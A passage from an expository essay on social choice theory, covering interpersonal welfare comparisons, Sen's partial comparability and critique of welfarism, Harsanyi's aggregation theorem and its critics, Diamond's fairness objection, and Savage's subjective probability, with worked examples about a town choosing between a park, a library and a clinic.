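Even these rules can't become more averse to inequality as it grows. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives the example of a judge who regards welfare levels of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Under full comparison, halving or doubling everyone's distance from 10 can't change the ranking, so the judge must also regard (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equally good as (10, 10). Someone could reasonably accept the gap in (9, 12) but think the gap in (6, 18) too wide.

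Prioritarian rules can express that view. They give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. In the town, the library then beats the park by 6.418 to 6.414. But if we add 1 to everyone's welfare, the park wins by 7.13 to 7.10. The rule therefore needs a ratio scale, and somebody has to decide what level of welfare counts as zero.

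These results depend on how the theory represents information, as well as on what we can compare. Sakamoto notes Michael Morreau and John Weymark's criticism that the conditions on scales only require the ranking to stay the same when the numbers change, and don't state that welfare is comparable. Everyone's numbers might double because we chose a smaller unit, or because everyone is living twice as well. The ranking should clearly stay the same in the first case, but the conditions require it to in the second case too. This makes it harder to read the theorem as proof that a reasonable person must choose between leximin and the total.

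### Partial comparability

Most of us are confident about some comparisons of welfare and unsure about others. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans. We can judge this without an exact way to compare Nero's welfare with anyone else's. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) develops a continuous range of assumptions between full comparison and none. Each person's welfare is given a weight that can vary within limits, and one option ranks above another only if its weighted total is larger for every set of weights within those limits.

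Suppose each resident's weight could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Compared with the library, the park gives Ann 4 more and Cat 1 more, but Ben 4 less. The park's advantage is smallest when Ann and Cat have a weight of 0.9 and Ben has 1.1. It is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.1 × 4 = 0.1, so the park still ranks above the library. The park's smallest advantage over the clinic is 0.9 × 8 − 1.1 × 2 − 1.1 × 4 = 0.6, so it ranks above the clinic too. But the library's advantage over the clinic could be anything from −0.1 to 2.1, so we can't rank those two.

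More generally, if the weights run from 1 − *e* to 1 + *e*, an option ranks higher when its net gain is larger than *e* times the combined size of everyone's gains and losses. When *e* is zero, this is the utilitarian ranking. As *e* grows, we can rank fewer pairs, until at 1 an option ranks higher only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Blackorby's *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (1975) proposed a different way to obtain a series of partial rankings, in which a person's influence varies from one decision to another and is larger the more strongly the person feels about the decision.

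Options that we can't rank aren't necessarily equally good. If the library gave everyone another 0.01 of welfare, it would be better than before, but we still couldn't rank it against the clinic. If the two had been equally good, that improvement would have made the library better than the clinic.

An incomplete ranking is enough for the town in this case, because the park is the best option and it doesn't matter how the other two compare. Sen argues that limited comparisons will often be enough to reach a decision. If the park became impossible, the town would need another way to choose, such as voting or drawing lots, but that seems acceptable when there is no good reason to call either building better.

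A series of choices is riskier. A town with the improved library could exchange it for the clinic and later exchange the clinic for the original library. Neither exchange would be for a lower-ranked option, yet everyone would end up worse off than at the start. The town can prevent this by keeping track of what it has given up, but its choices will then depend on the path it has taken, which is what Arrow wanted to avoid.

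Roberts suggests estimating the missing information instead. Suppose the residents' weights are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The probability that the library has a larger total than the clinic is then 1,919 in 1,920, and refusing to rank it higher looks too cautious. Roberts sees merit in ranking two options when one very probably has the larger total. He also interprets the Borda count as the estimate of total welfare a utilitarian would make if they knew only people's rankings and had no reason to think any step in a ranking larger than another. For Ann, Ben and Cat, that estimate is a three-way tie. Such estimates let a judge rank more options, but they need defending too, because somebody has to choose the probabilities.

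### Do such comparisons mean anything?

Arrow shared Robbins's doubts about comparing welfare. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's, because each was a quantity in one person's mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point, even if we could measure how strongly Ann wants the park, we couldn't say how strong her preference would have to be to offset Ben's opposite preference.

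Sen replies that this isn't a good reason to reject all comparisons, even between mental states. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. Harsanyi also defended such comparisons, which he thought we make by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. Neither argument gives an exact exchange rate between Ann's welfare and Ben's, but the example of Nero shows that rough comparisons are enough to reach some conclusions.

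A common proposal is to set each person's best option at 1 and their worst at 0. In the town, the scores would be:

| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The park, which had the highest total, now comes last. The method treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, although in the original table Ann's welfare varied by 8 points and Ben's by only 4. According to *Fair utilitarianism* (2020), measuring and comparing utilities is still a key difficulty in applying utilitarianism. The paper proposes another scale, which is based on people's choices in risky situations and ensures that a transfer from a rich person to a poor one counts as an improvement.

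We could also compare something other than mental states. Sen points out that people who live in lasting poverty or under oppression may learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what they can get. Cat may report being fairly content if she has become used to being ill, even though she still can't reach a doctor. Sen prefers to compare capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Rawls's primary goods are easier to measure, but they leave out differences in what people need. Someone with an income well above the poverty line may still be badly off if they need kidney dialysis.

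This reduces Robbins's problem, because other people can check how far Cat lives from a doctor. But somebody must still decide which capabilities matter and how much, and people will disagree. Sen notes that if welfare comparisons are matters of opinion, combining different people's opinions about them looks like another social choice problem.

### Is welfare all that matters?

All the rules in this section are welfarist, except where they use other information to break ties. Welfarism is the view that social goodness depends only on individuals' welfare. Blackorby and Bossert explain that it follows from three conditions: an unrestricted domain, independence, and the requirement that two options be equally good if each person is as well off under one as under the other.

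To see why, suppose that in one profile the options *x* and *y* give people the same welfare as *w* and *z* do in another. Because the domain is unrestricted, the rule must also handle a third profile, in which *x* and *w* both give people the welfare *x* gave in the first, and *y* and *z* both give the welfare *y* gave. There, *x* and *w* are equally good, and so are *y* and *z*, so *x* must rank against *y* as *w* does against *z*. By independence, the same holds in the original two profiles. (The proof needs a few more steps if the pairs overlap.) The rule can therefore use only the welfare that options produce to rank them.

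As Sen observed in *On Weights and Measures* (1977), moral principles often work in this way, by making certain kinds of information inadmissible. He criticised welfarism in two papers of 1979, *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* and *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*. The following example is of the kind he used. Peter is again rich and Paul poor:

| | Peter | Paul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
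| Nothing changes | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| A tax moves money from Peter to Paul | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| There is no tax, but Paul beats Peter | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Paul is cruel, and he enjoys the beating as much as he would have enjoyed the money. Many people would approve of the tax but not of the beating. A welfarist can't distinguish the two, because both give Peter and Paul the same welfare. The utilitarian, leximin and prioritarian rules all imply that the beating is better than leaving Peter alone. To meet Sen's objection, we have to consider more than welfare, such as Peter's rights. We can still judge by consequences, because the beating is part of what happens, just as Paul's pleasure is.

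Blackorby and Bossert defend welfarism with a principle from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Otherwise, they argue, we risk recommending gestures that help no one. They also want a broad idea of welfare, in which liberty and autonomy count because they contribute to a person's life. A welfarist could then say that the beating harms Peter more than the table shows. This may often be true, but it changes the example instead of answering it. If we lower Peter's number because the beating is wrong, we have used a moral judgement to measure his welfare, and can't then use his welfare to explain that judgement.

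Ng (1990) confines welfarism to the moral assessment of consequences. Paul's motive can then be bad even if the results of the beating are as good as those of the tax. But someone who thinks being beaten is a worse thing to happen to Peter than being taxed will still disagree that the results are equally good.

Combining welfare with other considerations is also difficult, because a fixed penalty makes sense only if the unit of welfare is fixed. A judge might subtract 2 from the beating's total of 15, leaving 13, which is below the 14 for no change. But if we triple everyone's scale and keep the penalty at 2, the scores become 43 and 42, and the beating scores higher.

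Roberts shows that if we can compare levels and gains but nothing more, a judge who otherwise adds up welfare has only two ways to take the beating into account. One is to rank every outcome with a beating below every outcome without one, however much welfare is at stake. The other is to rank outcomes by average welfare and change the weights on Peter's and Paul's welfare when there is a beating. Changing the weights doesn't help in this example, because Peter and Paul have an average of 7 if nothing changes, the beating leaves them with 8 and 7, and any weighted average of those is at least 7. To weigh the cruelty of the beating against the welfare it produces, the judge would have to measure welfare more exactly than a utilitarian does.

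## Does rational choice under risk require adding up utilities?

Comparing people's welfare made the utilitarian rule possible, but also maximin and several other rules. In the 1950s Harsanyi argued that anyone who is both rational about risk and impartial has to add up utilities. His two main arguments both use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the numbers that represent a person's preferences among lotteries, and assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

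### The impartial observer

Suppose a poor man recommends a distribution of income that favours the poor. Nobody else can tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. If he didn't know whether he was rich or poor, he couldn't be biased in this way.

*Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (Harsanyi, 1953) proposed that a judgement about society is impartial if a person would make it given an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) explains that Vickrey's observer doesn't know which income he will have but keeps his own tastes. Harsanyi's observer takes on the other person's tastes too, so someone who might turn out to be Cat has to value the clinic as Cat does.

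An observer with a 1/*n* chance of being each of *n* people faces a lottery. If the observer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of this lottery is the average of the utilities of being each person. The observer also ranks any lottery as Ann would when imagining being Ann, so the numbers for Ann's position are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for Ann. The social value of an option *x* is therefore

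*W*(*x*) = (1/*n*)(*U*₁(*x*) + … + *U*ₙ(*x*)).

If the numbers in the town's welfare table are the observer's utilities, the park averages 5, the library 4.67 and the clinic 4.33, so the observer chooses the park.

The observer has to imagine having other people's features and preferences. Mongin and Pivato remark in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Alice, as observer, can take on some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's features, but presumably not all. If she gave up all her own preferences, it would be unclear who was making the judgement. Two observers might also put Ann's and Ben's utilities on different scales and so reach different averages. Mongin points out that Harsanyi needs all observers to agree on these comparisons, and thinks Harsanyi gave no adequate reason why they would.

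### Rawls behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. His "veil of ignorance" hides more from them than Harsanyi's observer has to ignore, and he concluded that they would not maximise average utility.

He first objected to the equal probabilities. Having no idea who you will be is different from knowing that you are equally likely to be anyone. To get from one to the other, Harsanyi relied on Laplace's old and much-criticised principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Rawls also rejected using expected utility, or any probabilities, for this choice. He thought people behind the veil would use maximin, which judges each society by its worst position, so in the town they would choose the library.

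Mongin and Pivato note that someone could accept some of these objections without the others. For example, an observer might use probabilities but not equal ones. If she gives herself a 1/2 chance of being Ben and a 1/4 chance of being each of the others, the library averages 5 and the other two buildings 4.25. Another observer could choose different probabilities, and ignorance gives us no way to decide between them. We could instead insist on equal chances because people deserve equal consideration. This seems a better defence, since nobody is waiting to find out who they will be, but it means that the equal weights come from a moral assumption and not from a theory of rational choice.

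Harsanyi replied mainly by attacking maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker who can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she must fly there, and there is a tiny chance that the plane will crash. Maximin compares only the worst results, so it requires her to stay in New York, however good the Chicago job is and however unlikely a crash is.

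Rawls recommended maximin for people behind the veil, not for everyday decisions like this, because people behind the veil would have no probabilities to go on and some positions in society might be intolerable. This answers the example, but it requires the veil to hide how many people are in each position. If the parties knew that a million people would be in one position and a single person in another, they would have a natural basis for probabilities. It is hard to see why knowing these numbers would bias anyone.

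### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument, from 1955, doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. It considers lotteries over outcomes for the whole society and makes three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The social observer's preferences among them do so too.
- The two are connected by the ex ante Pareto principle, which applies before anyone knows how a lottery will turn out. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If somebody prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

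According to the aggregation theorem, there are then positive weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that, for every lottery *p*,

*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for the two-person case that makes it easier to see where the addition comes from. Suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities both run from 0 to 1, and *W*(*a*, *b*) is society's utility when Ann's is *a* and Ben's is *b*, with *W*(0, 0) = 0.

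We begin with outcomes in which Ben has 0. Ann is indifferent between having *a* for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise. Ben is indifferent too, because he gets 0 either way. Society must therefore also be indifferent, so *W*(*a*, 0) = *a* · *W*(1, 0). Similarly, *W*(0, *b*) = *b* · *W*(0, 1).

Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
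| Together | Ann has *a*, Ben has *b* | both have 0 |
| Separately | Ann has *a*, Ben has 0 | Ann has 0, Ben has *b* |

Ann has an even chance of *a* in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of *b*. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss to the other, so society must be indifferent. Since society also maximises expected utility, ½*W*(*a*, *b*) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*). Combining this with the earlier results gives

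*W*(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *W*(1, 0) + *b* · *W*(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum, and the weights are positive because society prefers an outcome that is better for one person and no worse for the other. ∎

A curved social function would break one of these steps. Suppose society tried to help the worse off by adding the square roots of people's utilities. With Ben at 0, a sure utility of ½ for Ann would score 0.71, while a fair coin toss giving her 1 or 0 would score 0.5 on average. Society would prefer the sure result even though Ann and Ben are both indifferent. Ann's utilities already reflect how cautious she is, and the square root makes society more cautious on her behalf than she is.

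Maximin fails at the other step. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the toss in which Ann and Ben win together has an expected minimum of ½. In the toss in which they win separately, one of them always gets 0, so the expected minimum is 0. Maximin therefore ranks the first toss higher, although neither Ann nor Ben prefers it.

The proof assumes that any utility for Ann can occur together with any utility for Ben. Without this assumption, the theorem still gives a weighted sum, but the weights may not be unique. For instance, if Ann and Ben have identical preferences, we can move weight from one to the other without changing society's ranking.

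### Weights the theorem does not supply

Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, points out that both of Harsanyi's theorems concern a single profile of preferences and a single social ranking. Arrow asked for a rule that covers many profiles. His independence condition limits how the rule's results may differ between profiles, so it restricts nothing when there is only one. Harsanyi's options are also lotteries, and preferences over lotteries reveal cardinal information that a ranking of buildings leaves out.

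However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we treat the figures in the town's welfare table as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the park wins when everyone has a weight of 1. Tripling Ben's or Cat's weight changes the winner, just as tripling their numbers did before. All three sets of weights meet Harsanyi's conditions, and so would a set that gave Ann a million times as much weight as anyone else. The theorem also doesn't determine how the weights should change if people's preferences do.

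In 1955 Harsanyi acknowledged that different observers might use different weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that we can do better if we can compare people's levels of welfare. We then add a principle of impartiality, that exchanging Ann's and Ben's welfare levels makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Take Ann's and Ben's utility scales with the weights already built in. For any welfare levels *v* and *w*,

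*U*_Ann(*w*) + *U*_Ben(*v*) = *U*_Ann(*v*) + *U*_Ben(*w*).

Rearranging this shows that the gap between Ben's utility and Ann's is the same at *v* as at *w*. The two scales can then differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect any comparison of outcomes. So everyone's welfare counts equally, but only because somebody has made the interpersonal comparisons that Robbins rejected.

### Are these utilities a measure of welfare?

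Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism, because the numbers Harsanyi added up represent choices among lotteries rather than the welfare that utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose the town's table measures welfare correctly, but all three residents are cautious, and each one's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Ann would then be indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and a coin toss between 9 and 1, although the toss averages 5. An observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions and gives everyone equal weight would add up the square roots. This is the prioritarian rule, which ranks the library above the park even though the park gives more total welfare. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports the prioritarian rule over the utilitarian one in this case. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey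 and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen as saying that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

Weymark made a related point. If we cube the expected utility of every lottery, the new numbers rank the lotteries in the same order, so they represent Ann's preferences just as correctly, though they are no longer expected values. If we did this for everyone, social welfare would be the sum of the cube roots of the new numbers instead of their plain sum. The plain sum therefore depends on a choice of numbers that the preferences don't determine.

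Harsanyi's result still matters if Sen is right because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, it ties our view of inequality to our view of risk. In the example, the observer gives priority to the worse off because what is good for each resident already reflects caution about welfare. Someone who thinks a gamble is good for Ann exactly in proportion to her average welfare, and who accepts Harsanyi's other assumptions, has to be a utilitarian.

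Harsanyi and his defenders have replied to Sen in several ways. In a later encyclopedia article, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) argued that differences in these utilities show up in behaviour. If Ann's utility rises more from the clinic to the library than from the library to the park, she prefers the library for certain to an even chance of the park or the clinic. Since utilities have this meaning in the theory of risk, he thought we may use them in ethics too. But Ann might make that choice because she likes the library nearly as much as the park, or because she dislikes gambling. Mongin and Pivato note that the comparison of utility differences only restates her choice, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

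The philosopher John Broome made the missing assumption explicit and called it Bernoulli's hypothesis. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. This would make utility a measure of welfare, as Harsanyi needs. It also implies that a sure welfare of 5 is no better for Ann than a coin toss between 10 and 0, which sounds wrong at first. Broome replies that we may have no prior idea of what it means for one gain in welfare to be twice another. If so, we can use lotteries to define it.

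Greaves takes this further in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "welfare" was vague when Bentham and his followers wrote about adding it up. "Size" is vague in the same way, since someone who says that one box is twice the size of another could mean its height, its volume or the area of a side. Harsanyi picked one way to make "welfare" precise, and Greaves concludes that Harsanyi's critics are really arguing about what the word means.

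This defence works only if there is no better measure. One alternative is to ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Another is to ask how many people's small gains would outweigh one person's large gain, but this assumes the addition that Harsanyi was trying to justify. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also describe a method that avoids such assumptions by ranking changes directly. We would ask whether replacing the clinic with the library would be a bigger improvement for Ann than replacing the library with the park. If people can answer such questions consistently without thinking about gambles, they have an independent measure of welfare, and Sen's objection is not merely about terminology.

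Fleurbaey and Mongin tried to answer the objection on its own terms. They begin with a utilitarian who, like Bentham, ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's welfare, measured independently of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This sum must therefore rank riskless outcomes the same way as the sum of welfare.

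Adding up utilities and adding up welfare would rank outcomes differently if utility were the square root of welfare. Welfare levels of (5, 5) and (10, 0) have the same total, but their square roots add up to 4.47 and 3.16. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's welfare can vary in enough different ways, the two rankings match only when each person's utility scale differs from the welfare scale in nothing but its unit and zero point. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then also add up welfare, though perhaps with unequal weights.

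A critic can reject the assumption that Bentham's ranking extends in this way. If people are cautious about risks to their own welfare, a utilitarian who adds up welfare will sometimes favour a gamble that everyone would rather avoid, and so can't meet Harsanyi's conditions. The proof is therefore a good answer to the claim that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but not to someone who doubts that utilitarians should accept its premises.

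### One prize and a fair coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's premise that society's preferences should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Sen later took up the objection. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967) gives an example in which two people want a prize that only one of them can have. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 with the prize and 0 without it. Society can give the prize to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Total utility is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights treats the two methods as equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

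Someone who agrees with Diamond has to give up the independence axiom for lotteries, at least for society. Suppose society is indifferent between giving the prize to Ann and giving it to Ben. Independence then lets us replace Ben with Ann in any lottery without making it better or worse. If we do this in a coin toss between Ann and Ben, Ann gets the prize either way, so the original toss is only as good as giving the prize to Ann.

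Harsanyi answered in 1975 that social decisions should meet at least the standards of rationality we expect of individuals. Sen replied that this begged the question, because Diamond's example was meant to test whether independence was one of those standards. Mongin and Pivato describe a similar example by Mark Machina, in which a mother can give a present to either of her two children. She would be happy for either child to have it but prefers to decide by a random draw, which doesn't seem irrational.

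Harsanyi's more interesting answer was that Ann and Ben have already been through a "great lottery of life". Before anyone knew who would be Ann and who would be Ben, each had an equal chance of being the lucky one, so another toss adds nothing. This argument would justify far too much, since a society that reserved every good job for the nobility could say that everybody had the same chance of being born a noble. Simon Grant and colleagues replied more formally in 2010 that a lottery over who people are need not follow the same principles as a lottery over what happens to them.

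We could defend expected utility by treating Ann's getting the prize after a fair toss and her getting it because somebody picked her as different outcomes, but this either changes the example or can conflict with the Pareto principle. If the unfairness of picking Ann makes Ben worse off, his utility isn't 0 in both cases, as the example assumed. If it makes nobody worse off, a society that makes Ann and Ben both slightly worse off to avoid it violates the Pareto principle.

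A different solution keeps the Pareto principle and weakens independence. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, developed such rules, which allow society to prefer a random choice between two people with equal claims. A simple example is *U*_Ann + *U*_Ben + *U*_Ann · *U*_Ben, where each *U* is that person's expected utility. Giving the prize to Ann scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, while tossing a fair coin for it scores ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25.

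But once the coin has chosen Ann, the same formula gives a score of 1 to awarding her the prize and 1.25 to tossing again, so a society following it would toss forever. Machina's mother can stop after one draw because she remembers that the other child has already had a chance. This is sensible, but it makes the best choice depend on what could have happened earlier as well as on what can happen now.

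Other research suggests that dropping expected utility doesn't necessarily take us far from Harsanyi's conclusion. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) proved similar, broadly utilitarian results for a fixed population without requiring individuals or society to satisfy any of the expected utility axioms. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) replaces Harsanyi's Pareto principle with a condition that covers only people who are certain to exist. This condition applies when one prospect gives them at least as good a chance as another of reaching any given level of utility.

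### Equal chances or equal results?

Suppose there is a third way to handle the prize, in which a sponsor provides one for both Ann and Ben if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The utilities, with Ann's first, are:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Toss for the prize | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Both win or neither does | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

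The expected total is 1 in every row. Someone who cares about equality ex ante compares people's expected utilities, so she ranks giving the prize to Ann worst and considers the other two equally good. Someone who cares about equality ex post compares what people end up with. He prefers the last row, where Ann and Ben always get the same, and is indifferent between the first two, where one person always wins and the other loses.

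His view conflicts with Harsanyi's Pareto principle, since Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the last two rows. The second part of the aggregation theorem's proof depended on treating those rows as equally good. He can therefore accept that society should maximise expected utility and still reject the theorem.

Mongin and Pivato give an example in which he has to override what everybody wants:

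| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45 |
| Smaller gap | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the larger gap, and so does anyone who judges equality ex ante, because the two have equal chances in both rows and the larger gap has the higher average. But a judge who adds up square roots will score the larger gap 3 + 9 = 12 and the smaller gap 5 + 8 = 13, however the coin lands. This judge knows before the toss that the smaller gap will look better afterwards, so it would be odd to choose the larger one just because nobody knows yet who will lose. Still, Ann and Ben could reasonably ask whose interests the judge serves by refusing them a gamble they both want.

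The two views can also disagree when people's chances are unequal. Suppose one policy gives Ann a utility of 3 and Ben 1 for certain, while another uses a coin flip to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The coin flip gives each an expected utility of 2, so it is more equal ex ante, but it always leaves a gap of 4 instead of 2. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, who used this example, favored judging policies by their results. They wrote that policymakers "should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". They observed that a government that takes this advice will typically spend more on preventing disasters such as terrorist attacks, which pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people very badly.

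An obvious compromise is to average the two views' measures: the lower of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, and the expected value of whichever utility turns out to be lower. Giving the prize to Ann then scores 0, tossing for it scores ¼, and the arrangement in which both win or neither does scores ½. This ranking respects both Diamond's preference for the coin and the preference for equal results. But Fleurbaey has warned that such averages can have the faults of both views. They may go against what everyone prefers, and may reject a prospect that would have led to a better result however the coin landed.

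Fleurbaey's own proposal (2010) keeps the ex ante Pareto principle only for choices between prospects without risk, or between prospects in which everyone shares the same fate. It scores each possible result by the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, then takes the expected value of those scores. If we judge results by adding up the square roots of people's utilities, a result of 1 and 0 is as good as ¼ each. An even chance of both winning or neither winning therefore scores ½, while tossing a coin for a single prize scores ¼. Giving the prize to Ann also scores ¼, so Ben still has no claim to a toss.

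## What happens when people disagree about facts as well as values?

Harsanyi's arguments suit a coin toss because Ann and Ben both know that the probability of heads is one half. Most public decisions don't come with agreed probabilities. Two residents may disagree about both how likely a flood is and how much damage they could tolerate. Before we can combine their preferences, we need an account of how one rational person chooses without being told the probabilities.

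### Savage's theory

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, described such choices in terms of states, consequences and prospects. A state is a full description of the relevant facts, which the person doesn't know. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. A prospect, which Savage called an act, assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, you have five good eggs in a bowl for an omelette and a sixth that may be rotten:

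| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, extra washing-up | five-egg omelette, extra washing-up |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Each row is a prospect. Unlike a lottery, it comes without probabilities. Savage found them in the person's preferences among prospects, provided that these satisfy seven axioms. Four of them do most of the work:

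- Ordering: the person has a complete and transitive ranking of all prospects.
- The sure-thing principle: if two prospects have the same consequences in some states, what those shared consequences are makes no difference to which prospect the person prefers.
- State independence: learning which state is the true one never changes how the person ranks two consequences.
- Consistent betting: if the person would rather bet on one event than on another, this stays true when the prize changes.

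Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy without waiting for the result.

State independence looks easier to refute. Someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic may prefer the bathing suit until they learn that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replied that consequences, in his sense, are experiences, such as swimming with friends or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and not possessions such as a bathing suit. The person can rank those experiences without knowing where the picnic is.

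We can find out which of two events someone thinks more likely by offering a prize and seeing which event they would rather bet on. We can get a numerical probability by comparing an event with many equally likely ones. Suppose Ann considers a coin fair and thinks all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses are equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on any 614 of these sequences, but would rather bet on any 615 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is about 0.6. Savage didn't need to assume that such a coin exists, because another of his axioms guarantees that the states can be divided as finely as the argument needs.

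He could then treat prospects as lotteries. He proved that preferences among them obey the independence axiom for lotteries, and he constructed utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. According to his theorem, a person who satisfies the axioms ranks any prospect that gives *x*₁ in state 1, *x*₂ in state 2 and so on by the value of

*q*₁*U*(*x*₁) + *q*₂*U*(*x*₂) + … + *q*ₖ*U*(*x*ₖ).

Here *U* is a utility function, unique except for its unit and zero point, and the *q*s are the person's subjective probabilities, which are unique. The list of states is finite here for simplicity, but Savage's axioms require infinitely many. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) repeat the economist David Kreps's description of this derivation as the "crowning glory of decision theory".

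The axioms don't specify which probabilities anyone should have. *On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts this approach with that of John Maynard Keynes, who proposed in 1921 that evidence supports a proposition to an objective degree, independent of anyone's preferences. Savage thought that enough shared evidence would usually bring people's opinions close together. But he accepted that honest people who reason correctly and talk freely may still disagree, and said that this did not distress him. Such disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to combine their preferences.

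### Agreement for opposite reasons

Ann and Ben both claim a strip of land between their gardens. They can split it, which gives each a utility of 0, or go to court. Whoever wins would gain 20 and whoever loses would lose 25, since the case is expensive. Each thinks that the judge will probably see things their way:

| | Ann wins | Ben wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ben's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
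| Ann's utility | 20 | −25 |
| Ben's utility | −25 | 20 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Ann and Ben each expect 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 from the lawsuit. Both prefer it to splitting the land, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too. But their utilities will add up to −5 whoever wins.

Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity" in 1997. Ann and Ben both want the lawsuit because their disagreement about who will win cancels out their disagreement about who ought to win. Their agreement isn't always misleading. In Mongin and Pivato's version, the loser loses only 10, so each person expects to gain 8 and the total gain is 10 whoever wins. An observer would then also judge the lawsuit worthwhile, but Ann and Ben's agreement still isn't good evidence that it is, because each hopes for a result that the other thinks unlikely.

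*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each must think he has more than a five in six chance of winning. Opposing values and beliefs can also produce agreement in politics. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes citizens who all want their state to leave a union. Some want it to be open to the world and believe independence would open it, while the others want it isolated and believe independence would isolate it.

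### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that such cases are instances of a general conflict. Suppose that Ann, Ben and the social observer all satisfy Savage's axioms, and that Ann and Ben agree in ranking at least one pair of prospects. If Ann and Ben differ in both their utility functions and their subjective probabilities, the observer's preferences cannot respect the ex ante Pareto principle.

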